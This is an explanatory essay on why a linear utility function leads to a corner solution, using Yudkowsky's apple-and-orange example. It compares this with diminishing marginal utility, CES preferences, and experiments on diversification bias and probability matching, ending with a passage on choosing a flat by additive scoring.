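# Why a utility function with linear trade-offs between goods picks only one good, and whether human preferences do the same

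## A million choices between an apple and an orange

A utility function assigns a number to each possible outcome, with higher numbers for outcomes the agent prefers. Economists use utility functions to model what consumers buy, and decision theorists use them to describe how any consistent agent would act. In the simplest kind, a linear utility function, each extra unit of a good adds the same amount to the total, however much of that good the agent already has. If an agent with a linear utility function must divide a fixed number of choices between two goods, it will put every choice into the good it values more, even if it values that good only slightly more.

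Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes on rationality and artificial intelligence, used this result to make a point about people in *Self-Integrity and the Drowning Child*. The piece, posted on 24 October 2021, is an excerpt from a long work of online fiction. The speaker, the Watcher, teaches in an imaginary civilisation where, according to Yudkowsky and Ravid in *Dath Ilan*, standard schooling includes training in rationality. The Watcher's class has been arguing over whether an adult should ruin expensive clothes to rescue a drowning child. One pupil, Keltham, has insisted on taking fifteen seconds to undress first, on the ground that his utility function is what it is.

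The Watcher says that an agent whose utility function values an apple 1% more than an orange, if offered a million choices between the two, "will choose a million apples and zero oranges". The division between most people's selfish and unselfish sides "is not like that", the Watcher says, and "you cannot feed it all with unselfish choices whatever the ratio". The two sides are parts of a person in a looser sense, "not selfish and unselfish components in their utility function". The Watcher suggests that the Keepers, an order in the story with far more rigorous training in rationality, might be an exception, but then doubts even that.

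The argument is that a person's selfish and unselfish sides are not two terms in a utility function. If they were, one would carry more weight, and the person would act on that side every time. Most people continue to act on both.

The passage gives no evidence for the middle step, which is easy to believe but is only a story character's assertion. The first step omits a condition on which the whole result depends. The Watcher speaks of "something with a utility function" without saying that the 1% premium must be the same for the millionth apple as for the first. The story also uses its terms loosely. A few lines earlier, the Watcher tells the other children what might make sense given their "own utility functions", so the passage does not plainly deny that people have such functions. It does deny that selfishness and unselfishness are two entries in a single utility function.

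### Marginal value, exchange rates and two kinds of function

The numbers in a utility function have no natural unit. In an earlier essay, *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities* (2017), Yudkowsky gives an apple the value 1, an orange 2 and a plum 0.5, and notes that doubling all the numbers would leave the agent's behaviour unchanged. Adding a million to every total would not change it either. The numbers show the relative values of the goods, so in this example an orange is worth two apples or four plums.

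The marginal value of a good is what one more unit of it adds, given what the agent already has. The exchange rate between two goods, which economists call the marginal rate of substitution, is how much of one the agent would give up for one more unit of the other. It equals the ratio of the two marginal values, according to a Macmillan textbook. If one more apple adds 1.01 and one more orange adds 1, the agent will give up as many as 101 oranges for 100 apples, but not 102.

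*Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities* uses a trader named Alice to show why an agent should have steady exchange rates between goods. Alice starts with 8 apples and 1 orange. She trades the 8 apples for 2 oranges, then an orange for 2 apples, then another orange for 3 apples. She ends with 5 apples and 1 orange, three apples fewer than she started with. As long as she values apples, this leaves her worse off, whatever the relative worth of the two fruits.

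Alice's loss is a reason to have a utility function, but it doesn't show that the function should be linear. Suppose she had accepted only trades that raised her utility, and that more fruit of either kind always raises it. Her utility would have risen with each trade, so she could not have finished with fewer apples and the same number of oranges. This holds for a utility function of any shape. Her exchange rate could shift as her basket filled, so that she gave four apples for an orange when she had plenty of apples and only one when she had few, and still nobody could trade her into a loss. The same essay makes a similar point about money, where a gain of five million dollars need not be worth five times as much as a gain of one million.

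There is a second distinction that the word "components" tends to hide. A utility function is additive if it consists of a separate part for each good and the parts are summed:

U = v(a) + w(o)

Here *a* is the number of apples, *o* the number of oranges, and *v* and *w* are any rules that turn a quantity into a value. An additive function is linear only when both rules are plain multiplication, such as 1.01 times *a* and 1 times *o*. Oregon State University's *Consumer Choice*, an open textbook, calls the additive form "the key" to goods that a consumer will swap at a constant rate, but a constant rate also requires both rules to be linear.

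In an example from *Utility Maximization*, a set of teaching notes, a consumer's utility is 2*y* + √*x*. The two terms are added, but the square root makes each further unit of *x* worth less than the one before. With $2 to spend, and prices of $1 for *x* and $8 for *y*, the consumer does best to buy only *x*. If the price of *y* falls to $2, the best purchase is a quarter of a unit of *x* and seven eighths of a unit of *y*. So a person's utility could be the sum of a selfish term and an unselfish term, and they could still divide their choices between the two.

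### Why the best basket holds only apples

Let an orange be worth 1 and an apple 1.01, at every quantity. The agent's utility is

U = 1.01a + o

Each of the million choices yields exactly one piece of fruit, so a + o = 1,000,000, and the number of oranges is 1,000,000 − a. Putting that into the first equation gives

U = 1.01a + 1,000,000 − a = 1,000,000 + 0.01a

Each apple chosen instead of an orange raises utility by 0.01, so utility is highest at a million apples and no oranges, where U = 1,010,000.

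The same answer follows without algebra. Take any basket that contains at least one orange and swap that orange for an apple. The basket's value rises by 0.01, so no basket with an orange in it can be the best one. This would be true even if an apple were worth only a ten-thousandth of a per cent more than an orange. It is also true for any number of choices, though a million makes the result look stranger. The agent need not plan ahead or count its fruit, because what it already holds does not affect the value of the next apple or orange. Every choice is therefore the same problem, and an agent that takes the apple once has no reason to switch later.

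When the best choice contains only one of the goods, economists call the outcome a corner solution. A plainer name is "collapse." On a graph with apples on one axis and oranges on the other, the affordable baskets form a straight line between the axes, and the best basket lies at one end.

The method students usually learn for maximizing utility fails when the answer is a corner solution. It looks for the basket at which the last dollar spent on each good adds the same utility. This works when marginal value falls as quantity rises, because the consumer can shift spending away from the good that gives less per dollar until the two are equal. With a linear function, shifting spending doesn't change what either good gives per dollar. *Utility Maximization* tries the method on u = 2x + y, with ten dollars to spend and both goods at a dollar each, and finds that it requires a single number to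 equal both 2 and 1. Neither good's quantity appears in the equations, so changing the basket can't remove the contradiction. The answer is to buy ten units of *x*. The method fails in the same way in a worked example from Macmillan, in which a diner named Antonio should order all fries and no burgers.

### When the goods have prices

Yudkowsky's agent pays the same for either fruit, so every purchase is the same choice. When prices differ, the agent has to compare how much utility each good adds per dollar. Oregon State University gives the general calculation. Let utility be αA + βB, let the prices be P<sub>A</sub> and P<sub>B</sub>, and let the budget be I. Spending everything on the first good buys I/P<sub>A</sub> units and yields αI/P<sub>A</sub>, while spending everything on the second yields βI/P<sub>B</sub>. The budget cancels, so the agent spends all of it on the good with the higher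 ratio of α/P<sub>A</sub> and β/P<sub>B</sub>. FIU's *Intermediate Microeconomics* explains that each dollar should go where it buys the most utility, and with a linear function that is the same good for every dollar.

Textbook examples use goods that the buyer considers interchangeable. Someone who likes Coke and Pepsi equally, and finds Coke at $1 and Pepsi at $1.50, has no reason to buy any Pepsi. The lecture notes *Corner solutions* give the example of a driver who has $30 to spend on petrol and thinks BP and Exxon are identical. The driver can buy ten units of BP at $3 or fifteen of Exxon at $2, and so buys only Exxon.

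Prices can also reverse the result for the fruit. Suppose an orange costs $1.00 and an apple costs $1.02. The apple yields about 0.99 units of utility per dollar and the orange yields 1, so the agent buys only oranges, even though it still values each apple more. The linear agent is indifferent only when an apple costs exactly $1.01, because the two fruits then yield the same utility per dollar. At that price, all apples, all oranges and any mixture that uses up the budget are equally good.

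The rule extends to any number of goods. Given a thousand kinds of fruit in unlimited supply, the agent still buys only one kind, barring a tie. If supply is limited, the agent may buy several. *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities* describes a hospital administrator, Robert, who wants only to save as many lives as possible and values them all equally. His options include $10,000 of training for nurses that would save an expected 100 lives, a $100,000 dialysis machine that would save 3, and a $1,000,000 liver transplant that would save 1. His utility is linear in lives, yet he may well fund several of these, because he can buy the training only once and must then turn to the next-best option. An observer who saw Robert's accounts but did not know that each option was available only once might conclude that he valued variety. Yudkowsky's example rules out this case by assuming that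 the apples never run out.

### What the weights do, and what mixing costs

In a linear utility function with weights of 1.01 on apples and 1 on oranges, the weights determine only which good the agent takes, so it chooses an apple all million times. In some other utility functions, the weights determine how the agent divides its choices between the goods. *Utility Maximization* works through one that multiplies the quantities of the two goods together, with exponents of one quarter on *x* and three quarters on *y*. At equal prices, the consumer spends a quarter of the budget on *x* and three quarters on *y*. An agent with a function of that form, and exponents in the ratio of 1.01 to 1, would take about 502,500 apples and 497,500 oranges.

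The agent's choices therefore change only when the apple's value crosses the orange's value of 1. If the apple's value falls from 1.01 to 0.99, utility becomes 1,000,000 − 0.01a, which is highest at no apples, so a change of 0.02 in one weight reverses a million choices. Raising it from 1.01 to 100 changes none of them, because the agent was already taking every apple on offer.

This limits what an observer can learn from such an agent's choices. A million apples in a row shows that an apple is worth at least as much to it as an orange, but not how much more. To find the exchange rate, the observer would have to vary the terms, offering 1,000 apples against 1,005 oranges and then against 1,015, and see where the agent switches. At a rate of 1.01 oranges per apple, it takes the apples in the first case and the oranges in the second. Robert's accounts don't reveal his exact price per life either.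 If he accepts every option that costs less than $500,000 per life and rejects every option above $600,000, and none lies in between, his behaviour fits prices of $510,000 and $590,000 equally well.

Choosing apples every time does not show that an agent's utility function is linear. *Utility Maximization* includes a consumer whose utility is √(x² + y²), with $20 to spend on two goods that cost a dollar each. Ten of each gives a utility of about 14, while twenty of either one gives 20. This consumer buys only one good because any mixture is worse, even though the rate at which it would trade one good for the other varies with how much of each it has. Ties aside, a linear utility function is enough to make an agent choose only one good, but other functions can do so too.

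When the weights are close, the linear agent loses very little by choosing a mix of fruit instead of only apples. An even split of 500,000 apples and 500,000 oranges scores 505,000 + 500,000 = 1,005,000, against 1,010,000 for apples alone. The loss is 5,000, or about 0.5% if an empty basket counts as zero. That percentage depends on the zero point, which is arbitrary, but the equivalent loss in fruit does not. Splitting evenly is as bad for the agent as losing about 4,950 of its million apples.

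An even split loses more as the weights move apart. If an orange is worth 1 and an apple is worth *w*, with *w* above 1, the split loses a fraction (*w* − 1)/(2*w*) of the best total.

| Value of an apple (orange = 1) | All apples | Even split | Loss from splitting |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 1,010,000 | 1,005,000 | 0.5% |
| 1.10 | 1,100,000 | 1,050,000 | 4.5% |
| 2 | 2,000,000 | 1,500,000 | 25% |
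| 10 | 10,000,000 | 5,500,000 | 45% |

These figures limit what Yudkowsky's comparison can show. When two goods are nearly tied, the theory predicts that a person with a linear utility function will choose only the better one, but choosing the other loses very little. Such a person might take plenty of oranges through slight carelessness, or from a faint pleasure in variety that the function left out, and be hardly worse off. Mixed choices at a ratio of 1.01 to 1 are therefore weak evidence that someone lacks a linear utility function. At 10 to 1 they are much stronger evidence, because a linear agent that split its choices evenly would lose nearly half of the utility it could have had. The Watcher makes the bolder claim that, at every ratio, a person's selfish side still needs something for itself, even when the unselfish choice is worth far more. The 1% difference in the example makes the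 arithmetic striking, but it is a poor test of that claim.

### What the proof assumes

If a person keeps choosing some apples and some oranges, and the stakes are too large for carelessness to explain it, at least one assumption of the proof is false for that person. Four assumptions matter, and Yudkowsky's conclusion depends on which of them fails.

The most obvious assumption is that marginal value is constant, so each swap of an orange for an apple adds 0.01, whether it is the first or the last. Someone who tires of apples doesn't meet this assumption and ends up choosing a mixture. That person still has a utility function, which may have separate terms for apples and oranges. If selfish and unselfish spending work the same way, the Watcher's observation about people is true, but the conclusion drawn from it is wrong.

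The proof separately assumes that an apple's value does not depend on how many oranges are in the basket. Suppose each further apple adds a constant amount when the number of oranges is fixed, but every possible pairing of an apple with an orange adds an extra millionth of an orange's value. The best basket is then 505,000 apples and 495,000 oranges. The bonus per pair is tiny, but this basket contains hundreds of billions of pairs, while a basket of only apples contains none. Here too the agent has a valid utility function, but it can't be split into one term for apples and one for oranges.

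A third assumption is that one ranking of baskets governs all the choices. Suppose instead that a person has two parts that take turns choosing, one that cares only for apples and one that cares only for oranges. The person will finish with half a million of each. Each part has a linear utility function and always picks the same fruit, as the proof requires. If an apple is worth 1.01 units of utility and an orange 1, the person as a whole gives up 5,000 units, but those values may not belong to either part or to the person. This possibility is the closest to what the Watcher describes, but showing that it is true takes much more evidence than mixed choices, because someone who merely tires of apples can end up with the same basket.

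Finally, the proof needs an exact exchange rate. The best basket is all apples if an apple is worth 1.01 oranges, and all oranges if it is worth 0.99. If there is no fact about where in that range an agent's rate lies, there is no fact about which basket is best. With fruit, the agent can toss a coin and lose at most 1%. But for goods less alike than two pieces of fruit, the range may be wide, and then the proof does not apply, because there is no single number to write in front of the *a*.

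## A week of fruit: when the tenth apple is worth less than the first

Someone who has just eaten nine apples will usually get less from a tenth than from a first orange. This is diminishing marginal utility, which means that each further unit of a good adds less value than the one before. An agent with diminishing marginal utility can rank every basket of fruit consistently, prefer a first apple to a first orange by 1%, and still divide a million choices almost equally between the two.

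Macmillan's *How to Compare Apples and Oranges*, part of an economics textbook, describes a shopper with $10 to spend on apples and oranges at $1 each. Her first apple adds 70 units of utility, her second 60 and her third 58. If she spends everything on oranges, the tenth orange adds only 9, so she gains 61 units by swapping it for a first apple. She should keep swapping until the last dollar spent on each fruit adds the same utility, which in her case means six apples and four oranges.

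The same rule settles the million choices. Let the agent's utility be

U = 1.01 ln(1 + a) + ln(1 + o)

where ln is the natural logarithm, which rises ever more slowly as the quantity inside it grows. Adding 1 inside each logarithm makes an empty basket worth zero. The first apple adds 0.70 to the total and the tenth adds about 0.10. When the agent already holds *a* apples, the marginal value of another is 1.01/(1 + a), and the marginal value of another orange is 1/(1 + o). If the two differed, the agent could do better by moving a choice from the lower to the higher, so at the best basket they are equal:

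1 + a = 1.01(1 + o)

Because a + o = 1,000,000, the best basket holds about 502,488 apples and 497,512 oranges. The apple's 1% premium results in about 1% more apples than oranges.

Choosing one fruit at a time, the linear agent always picks an apple, while this agent starts by alternating between apples and oranges. The first apple adds 0.700 and the first orange 0.693, so this agent takes an apple first. A second apple would then add only 0.410, so it takes an orange next. It alternates for the first 199 choices, then takes a second apple in a row at the 200th.

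To this agent, a million apples with no oranges are worth only as much as the best mixture of about 2,070 pieces of fruit. If it splits a million pieces evenly, it loses the equivalent of about twelve pieces compared with the best mixture. The linear agent with the same 1% premium loses about 4,950 apples' worth by splitting evenly.

Diminishing marginal value leads to a mixture only if the agent makes enough choices. Suppose the weight on apples is 6 instead of 1.01, and the agent chooses only seven pieces of fruit, enough for a week. The seventh apple still adds 0.80, more than the 0.69 of a first orange, so the agent takes seven apples. Given a million choices, it takes about 143,000 oranges, and even at a weight of 100 to 1 it would take about 9,900. With enough choices, a utility function of this shape produces the mixing that the Watcher describes, whatever the ratio of the weights.

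### From an even split to a million apples

The linear agent and the logarithmic one are members of the same family. Economists write it as

U = (1.01a<sup>r</sup> + o<sup>r</sup>)<sup>1/r</sup>

and call it the constant-elasticity-of-substitution function, or CES. The number *r* fixes how quickly each fruit loses value relative to the other as the agent acquires more of it. At r = 1 the powers disappear and the function is linear. The elasticity of substitution, σ, is a number for how readily the agent swaps one good for the other when their relative price or weight changes. In this family it equals 1/(1 − r).

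The best basket follows from the same rule as before. The outer power multiplies both marginal values by the same amount, so it drops out of the comparison. At equal prices, what remains is

1.01a<sup>r−1</sup> = o<sup>r−1</sup>, which gives a/o = 1.01<sup>σ</sup>

The 1% premium compounds with the elasticity, as 1% interest on savings compounds with the years. At an elasticity of 1, the agent takes 1.01 apples per orange, so apples make up 50.2% of the basket. At 100, it takes about 2.7 apples per orange, or 73%. At 1,000, it takes nearly 21,000 apples per orange, or 99.995%. The table gives the number of apples in the best basket of a million pieces of fruit, first with an apple weight of 1.01 and then with an apple weight of 2. The orange weight is always 1.

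| Elasticity of substitution | r | Apples, at a weight of 1.01 | Apples, at a weight of 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (limit) | −∞ | 500,000 | 500,000 |
| 1 | 0 | 502,488 | 666,667 |
| 10 | 0.9 | 524,855 | 999,024 |
| 100 | 0.99 | 730,081 | 1,000,000 |
| 1,000 | 0.999 | 999,952 | 1,000,000 |
| Infinite | 1 | 1,000,000 | 1,000,000 |

The formula is undefined at r = 0 because it would require dividing by zero, but as r approaches 0 from either side, the preferences approach those of the function that multiplies the two quantities together. The logarithmic agent has almost the same preferences as that function.

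At the top of the table are perfect complements, goods that are useful only together, such as left and right shoes. If the agent wants fruit only for a salad that takes one apple and one orange, its utility is the smaller of the two quantities. It then takes half a million of each, whatever the weights. The linear agent is at the other end of the table. When *r* is greater than 1, beyond the linear case, the best basket is again all apples, because any mixture is worse than one of the single-fruit baskets. The consumer with utility √(x² + y²), who bought only one good, is an example, with *r* equal to 2.

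This family has no sharp boundary between agents that mix fruits and agents that pick almost only one. When an apple is worth 1% more than an orange, an agent with an elasticity of 1,000 takes 48 oranges in a million choices, too few for most observers to notice, even though it has diminishing marginal value. An agent with an elasticity of 10 picks a nearly even mix at that same 1%, but almost only apples when an apple is worth twice as much. An observer can tell such agents apart only by varying the terms of the choice, as with the linear agent's exchange rate.

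### One fruit a day

Diminishing marginal value has no effect on repeated choices if it wears off between them. Suppose the agent picks and eats one piece of fruit each day, and its appetite recovers fully overnight. It scores each day with the logarithmic function above, except that *a* and *o* now count only that day's fruit, and it adds up the scores. On the first day an apple adds 0.700 and an orange 0.693, so it takes the apple. These values don't change from day to day, so after a million days it has eaten a million apples, even though a second apple on the same day would have added only 0.410, far less than an orange.

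A function like this is separable over time, meaning that each day has its own term, which doesn't depend on what the agent ate the day before. An apple's marginal value falls with each apple eaten that day, but the agent eats only one piece of fruit a day, so it never reaches the point where it would switch to an orange. If it ate two pieces a day, it would eat one of each. With three, it would eat two apples and one orange. The proportion of oranges depends on how much fruit the agent eats each day, even though its liking for each fruit hasn't changed.

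An agent that eats one piece of fruit a day will mix apples and oranges only if what it ate yesterday affects the value of today's fruit. Suppose a first apple is again worth 1.01 and a first orange 1, and boredom lowers the value of either fruit by *s* if the agent ate the same kind the day before. Eating only apples then yields an average of 1.01 − *s* per day, and alternating yields 1.005. Alternating is better once *s* exceeds 0.005, so slight boredom is enough when an apple is worth only 1% more than an orange. If an apple were worth twice as much, *s* would have to exceed 0.5. A taste for variety could replace boredom if the agent values today's fruit more for being different from yesterday's.

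An agent that chooses its fruit each morning without looking ahead can miss this gain. If *s* is 0.008, an apple after an apple is worth 1.002, still more than an orange, so the agent has apples every day. But an orange today would be worth just 0.002 less than another apple, and it would add 0.008 to the value of tomorrow's apple. The standard argument for planning ahead is that someone who chooses a whole week's fruit at once can take account of how each day's choice affects the next.

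In *Diversification Bias* (1995), Read and Loewenstein doubted that people gain anything by planning their snacks ahead. They started from a CES function for oranges and candy bars in which *r* rises towards 1 as the time between servings grows. Suppose the elasticity between apples and oranges is 2 at a single sitting and doubles with each day between servings. At a gap of seven days it is 256, and apples make up about 93% of the best basket. At ten days it is 2,048, and the best basket of a million pieces of fruit contains no oranges. A person whose appetite recovers at that rate should plan a variety of foods for a single lunch, but the same dessert every second Sunday.

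### Snacks for the next three weeks

The evidence that people plan otherwise began with Itamar Simonson's *The Effect of Purchase Quantity and Timing on Variety-Seeking Behavior* (1990). Simonson asked students to choose three snacks to eat on three specified days. Of those who chose all three in advance, 64% picked three different snacks, compared with 9% of those who chose one on each day.

Read and Loewenstein repeated the experiment with 378 undergraduates in 16 economics and history classes that met once a week. The students could choose from Snickers bars, Oreo cookies, chocolate with almonds, tortilla chips, peanuts and crackers. Of those who chose week by week, 46% picked the same snack all three times, 46% picked two kinds and 8% picked three. Of those who chose at the first class for all three weeks, 18% picked one kind, 38% picked two and 45% picked three.

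Read and Loewenstein tested some good reasons people might have to plan for variety. People may spread their choices because they don't know which snack they will like, so one group tasted all six before choosing. They may also want to learn about the snacks for future use, so another group knew it would get samples of everything right after choosing. Neither group chose significantly less variety than the ordinary planners. The students who chose week by week might also have wanted variety but forgotten what they had eaten. Read and Loewenstein reminded some of them of their earlier choices, and those students still averaged 1.66 kinds of snack, compared with 1.61 without the reminder and 2.27 among the planners.

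The most direct evidence of error came from the planners. When the second and third snacks arrived, the experimenters asked whether the students would now prefer something else. Of the 84 who gave complete answers, 37 wanted at least one change, and 31 of those wanted changes that would have left them with less variety. Random changes of mind would have tended to increase variety, because with six snacks on offer most substitutions add a new kind. The question was hypothetical, since nobody could switch, but the students had no obvious reason to go back on their earlier choice.

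According to Read and Loewenstein, this happens partly because people treat a week's gap as if it were much shorter. They expect to be tired of Snickers next Tuesday because they would be tired of Snickers in ten minutes. The order of the planned snacks fits this explanation. Planners who picked two of one kind and one of another put the odd one in the middle 65% of the time, as if they would need a break from their favourite. Students who chose week by week did so 28% of the time. A further test used imaginary snacks. Graduate students who had just planned for three consecutive days chose an average of 1.90 kinds for three consecutive weeks, while those who considered the weeks first chose 2.17. With real snacks, the averages were 2.00 and 2.29, but the groups were small and the difference could easily have been chance.

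Read and Loewenstein also cite a study by Kahneman and Snell, who had people eat yogurt at a set time on seven consecutive days. On the first day, the participants predicted that they would like it much less by the seventh, but they ended up liking it slightly more.

The other part of the explanation is that people treat choices differently when they make them together, which Read and Loewenstein call choice bracketing. They tested this on Halloween in 1993 at two neighbouring houses. Thirteen children could each take any two candy bars at a single house, from large piles of Three Musketeers and Milky Way, and all 13 took one of each. Another 25 children took one bar at each house, less than a minute apart, and only 12 ended up with one of each. Both groups went home with two bars from the same selection, so boredom and when they ate the candy can't explain the difference.

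The result is striking, but the sample was small, and the experimenters assigned the children by the direction in which they were walking. We also can't infer much from it about how much the children lost. The two bars are so alike that many of the children may have been close to indifferent, and 12 out of 25 is about what random picking would give. A child who doesn't mind which bar it gets makes no mistake by taking one of each. The experiment does rule out a strong, stable taste for variety in the bucket as the explanation for the thirteen mixed pairs, because children with that taste would also have put together a mixed pair across two houses.

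Even among the students who chose on the day, a little over half had at least two kinds of snack in three weeks. If that came from boredom that lasted a week, those who chose two kinds should have tended to have the odd one in the middle week. They did so 10 times out of 36, close to the one in three expected by chance. Changing moods are a simpler explanation. Suppose an apple is worth 0.01 more than an orange on average, but the difference varies from day to day on a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.1. An agent that takes whichever fruit it would enjoy more that day will choose apples on about 54% of days, without getting tired of either fruit. Each choice follows the linear rule at that day's weights, but the exchange rate between the fruits is not fixed, as the rule normally assumes.

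### A full fridge

Moods also give people a sound reason to buy a variety, as long as they can choose each day which piece to eat. Suppose a person has a 60% chance of wanting an apple and a 40% chance of wanting an orange, independently each day, and gets 1 unit of utility from the fruit they want and nothing from the other. They buy two pieces for the next two days. Two apples give an expected utility of 0.6 a day, or 1.2 in total. With one of each, they can eat what they want on the first day, and there is a 48% chance that they want the leftover piece on the second, for a total of 1.48. But if they have to fix the order when they buy, one of each gives only 0.6 + 0.4 = 1.0, which is worse than two apples.

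Simonson's planners and those of Read and Loewenstein had to name a snack for each date, whereas most shoppers can decide what to eat when the time comes. Fox, Norman and Semple (2018), in *Choosing an n-Pack of Substitutable Products*, modelled mathematically when a varied pack is worth more to such a shopper than more of the favourite. Fox and Semple (2024), in *Testing a Theory of Strategic Multi-Product Choice*, compared a model of this kind with one large choice experiment, two smaller ones that followed people over time, and records of yogurt purchases in several markets. In the model, a person who opens the fridge considers both what they feel like eating and what they would leave for later. The model predicts that people who eat through their supply slowly will buy more variety than those who eat quickly, and the yogurt records fit this prediction. Fox and Semple conclude that people's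 choices fit sensible planning under uncertainty rather than a bias towards diversification.

Simonson and Winer (1992) had earlier found that shoppers who bought more containers of yogurt at once were more likely to include flavours they didn't usually buy. Read and Loewenstein took this as a sign of the bias, in which people plan for more variety than they will want. It fits the fridge model just as well, since shoppers can keep an unusual flavour until they feel like eating it. Simonson and Winer also found that people who bought in bulk were more likely to stick to their regular brand. They traced this partly to supermarkets shelving yogurt by brand, which suggests that the variety in a shopping basket depends partly on the shop.

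Fox and Semple's results don't explain away the students who wished for less variety. Those students couldn't rearrange their snacks, so they gained nothing from keeping their options open. People may be applying a habit that works well when they choose from a fridge at home to an experiment where it doesn't. That would still be a mistake in the experiment, but the experiment would then be a poor guide to how often people err at home.

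Later experiments leave little doubt that people diversify when they fill a basket. In *Neural Mechanisms of Choice Diversification* (2020), participants assembled 1,435 baskets of three products each. About 20% of the baskets held one kind of product, 47% held two kinds and 33% held three kinds, fairly close to the pattern among Read and Loewenstein's planners. The comparison between choosing ahead and choosing on the day has been examined less. In *Choice Bracketing revisited* (2025), Wong and Feldman recruited 896 Americans online and reran seven of the 18 studies in a 1999 review of bracketing, after preregistering their methods and analysis. Six of the seven results held up. They left out both snack experiments and the yogurt study because they classed these as field experiments, which they could not run as an online survey.

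The study in Wong and Feldman's set that most resembles the snack experiments is about free bread pudding. In the original study, people who imagined a week at a conference ordered an average of 2.3 puddings when they planned all seven days together, and 4 when they planned the weekdays and the weekend separately. Wong and Feldman also found that people ordered more puddings when they planned in two blocks, but they found no additional effect from splitting the week into seven separate pages. If people allowed themselves a little pudding for each separate decision, seven decisions should have produced far more orders than two.

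Other studies of how the presentation of options affects variety have had mixed results. Peer Community in Registered Reports' *Testing the replicability of diversification bias and partition dependence* (2022) describes a plan by Li and Feldman to repeat three studies of partition dependence, the tendency to spread choices across whatever categories the options come in. Wong and Feldman report that the effects in that project varied in size, the smallest being about a quarter of a standard deviation. In *Partition Dependence in Consumer Choice* (2018), Reichelson, Zax and colleagues accept that partition dependence exists, but they found in three experiments that visual groupings of products did not reliably change what people chose. FORRT's *The Offer Framing Effect*, an entry in a catalogue of replications, classes a 2024 replication as failed. That replication found that people preferred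 variety more when offered bundles than when offered single items, as O'Donnell and colleagues had found in 2023.

### Guessing the colour of five cards

People who choose a mix of snacks may simply like variety. The economist Ariel Rubinstein ruled out that explanation in *Irrational diversification in multiple decision problems* (2002) by using problems with only one right answer. In one, five cards are drawn at random from a deck of 100, of which 36 are green, 25 blue, 22 yellow and 17 brown. Each card goes into its own envelope, and the player guesses the colour in each, winning a prize for every correct guess.

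The guesser is in the same position as the linear agent, because each guess of green adds 0.36 to the expected number of prizes, each guess of blue adds 0.25, and so on, however many times the player has already guessed that colour. The best answer is five greens, for an expected 1.8 prizes. In two undergraduate classes, only 42% and 38% of the students gave that answer. About 30% chose two greens and one of each other colour, roughly copying the proportions in the deck, which psychologists call probability matching. Their answer yields an expected 1.36 prizes, about a quarter less than five greens.

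Diminishing marginal value can't justify these students' choices. In Rubinstein's example, 60% of the slots on a roulette wheel are red and 40% are white, and each correct guess out of five wins $1. Changing a guess from white to red raises the chance of winning that dollar from 40% to 60% without affecting the other four guesses. Anyone who prefers more money to less should therefore guess red every time, even if the fifth dollar is worth much less to them than the first.

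How many people diversify depends heavily on how the problem is described. Rubinstein asked 50 other undergraduates to imagine being detectives who each day had to place their only camera at one of four gates to photograph a messenger. The messengers used the gates in the same proportions as in the card problem: 36%, 25%, 22% and 17%. This time 70% chose the most popular gate on all five days. That is probably close to the maximum, because only about 69% of another class named the busiest gate when they had to choose a single gate at which to meet a friend. Most of the rest chose to pick a gate at random.

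When students weren't given probabilities, most of them diversified. Rubinstein asked two classes to guess the second major of five randomly selected economics students, with lottery tickets as prizes. Only 28% of one class and 7% of the other named the same subject five times. In another problem, 48 students estimated how many men of a certain type would prefer burgundy shirts and how many would prefer black, then chose shirts for five such men whose tastes they didn't know. Only 8% bought five shirts of one colour, and most of the others divided the shirts in roughly the proportions they had estimated. This problem is less clear-cut than the cards, since someone might think it odd to give five men the same shirt.

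Most of Rubinstein's students had nothing to win, and he doubted that a few dollars would have made them more careful. He describes a related 1998 experiment by Loomes that did offer a prize. People divided 20 green and 20 white balls between two bags, with 20 balls in each. One bag had a 65% chance of being chosen and the other 35%, and people won if a ball drawn from the chosen bag was green. Putting all the green balls in the likelier bag gives a 65% chance of winning, but fewer than 15% of people did this. Most put between 12 and 14 there. Putting in 13, or 65% of the green balls, matches the bag's probability of being chosen and gives a 54.5% chance of winning.

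People do better when the right strategy is listed for them. Gal and Baron, whose work Rubinstein also summarises, asked people to choose among four strategies for predicting repeated rolls of a die with four red faces and two green. Between 60% and 75% chose always predicting red. In experiments where people don't know the odds and learn from the outcome of each guess, some settle on the best option, while others learn the probabilities and match their guesses to them.

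Rubinstein suspects that matching comes from picturing a typical result. Five cards from the deck will probably look like two greens and a mixture of the other colours, so people bet on that picture and forget that they also have to guess which envelope holds which colour. Where the odds are vague, he thinks an instinct to explore may also contribute, even though the guesser can't learn from one guess to the next in these problems. *Irrational Diversification* (2011) reports a similar error in an experiment on portfolio choice. Subjects discarded the assets that looked unattractive on their own and split their funds equally among the rest, even when the resulting portfolio was worse for anyone who prefers more money to less.

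Whether mixing counts as a mistake depends on the person's goal. Rubinstein's students had a stated goal, and he reports that they recognised their mistake once he explained the problem. This is a teacher's impression rather than a measurement, and students may agree with a professor for other reasons. Still, the arithmetic is simple enough that it is hard to see how they could have defended their answers.

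The goal is less obvious with snacks. Read and Loewenstein favor the choice people make just before eating, which seems right for Snickers bars, since the only point of the snack is to enjoy it. This is much less clear for bread pudding, because someone who plans the whole week and orders two puddings may be acting on a concern for their health that they would lose sight of if they decided at each meal. Read and Loewenstein accept this, and point out that a smoker may find it easier to refuse a cigarette by treating it as a choice about whether to smoke at all. In such cases, wanting something different on the day doesn't show that the plan was wrong.

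The card problem also affects what we can infer about a person's selfish and unselfish sides from their mixed choices. The students who guessed two greens, a blue, a yellow and a brown mixed their guesses even though their objective was linear by construction. Someone who divides their efforts between themselves and other people might have diminishing marginal value for each, or moods that change from week to week. They might also be making the students' mistake, in which case they would choose differently once someone explained what they were losing by mixing.

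## Choosing a flat: when a utility function splits into one term per good

Yudkowsky's agent has one number for an apple and another for an orange, and values a basket by adding them up. One commenter feared that the story encourages people to think a utility function should factorise over whatever items come naturally to mind, which means having a separate function for each item and combining them by adding or multiplying.

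The same worry applies to the Watcher's conclusion that selfishness and unselfishness are not components of most people's utility functions. If how much someone values their own good depends on how other people are doing, their utility function could lack these components and still be consistent.

### Pros and cons that count twice

Wolfgang Schwarz introduces the problem in *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice*, a course text on decision theory, with a choice between two flats. Flat A is small and central and costs £800 a month. Flat B is larger, lies in the suburbs and costs £600. A renter might score them like this:

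| | Flat A | Flat B |
|---|---|---|
| Location | +2 | −2 |
| Size | −1 | +3 |
| Cost | −3 | −1 |
| Total | −2 | 0 |

Flat B wins. The renter then adds two lines, one for the length of the commute and one for how late they can get up, each worth +1 for A and −1 for B. The totals become 0 for A and −2 for B, so flat A wins. The renter has learned nothing new about either flat, and the result changed only because they counted the advantages of a central location three times.

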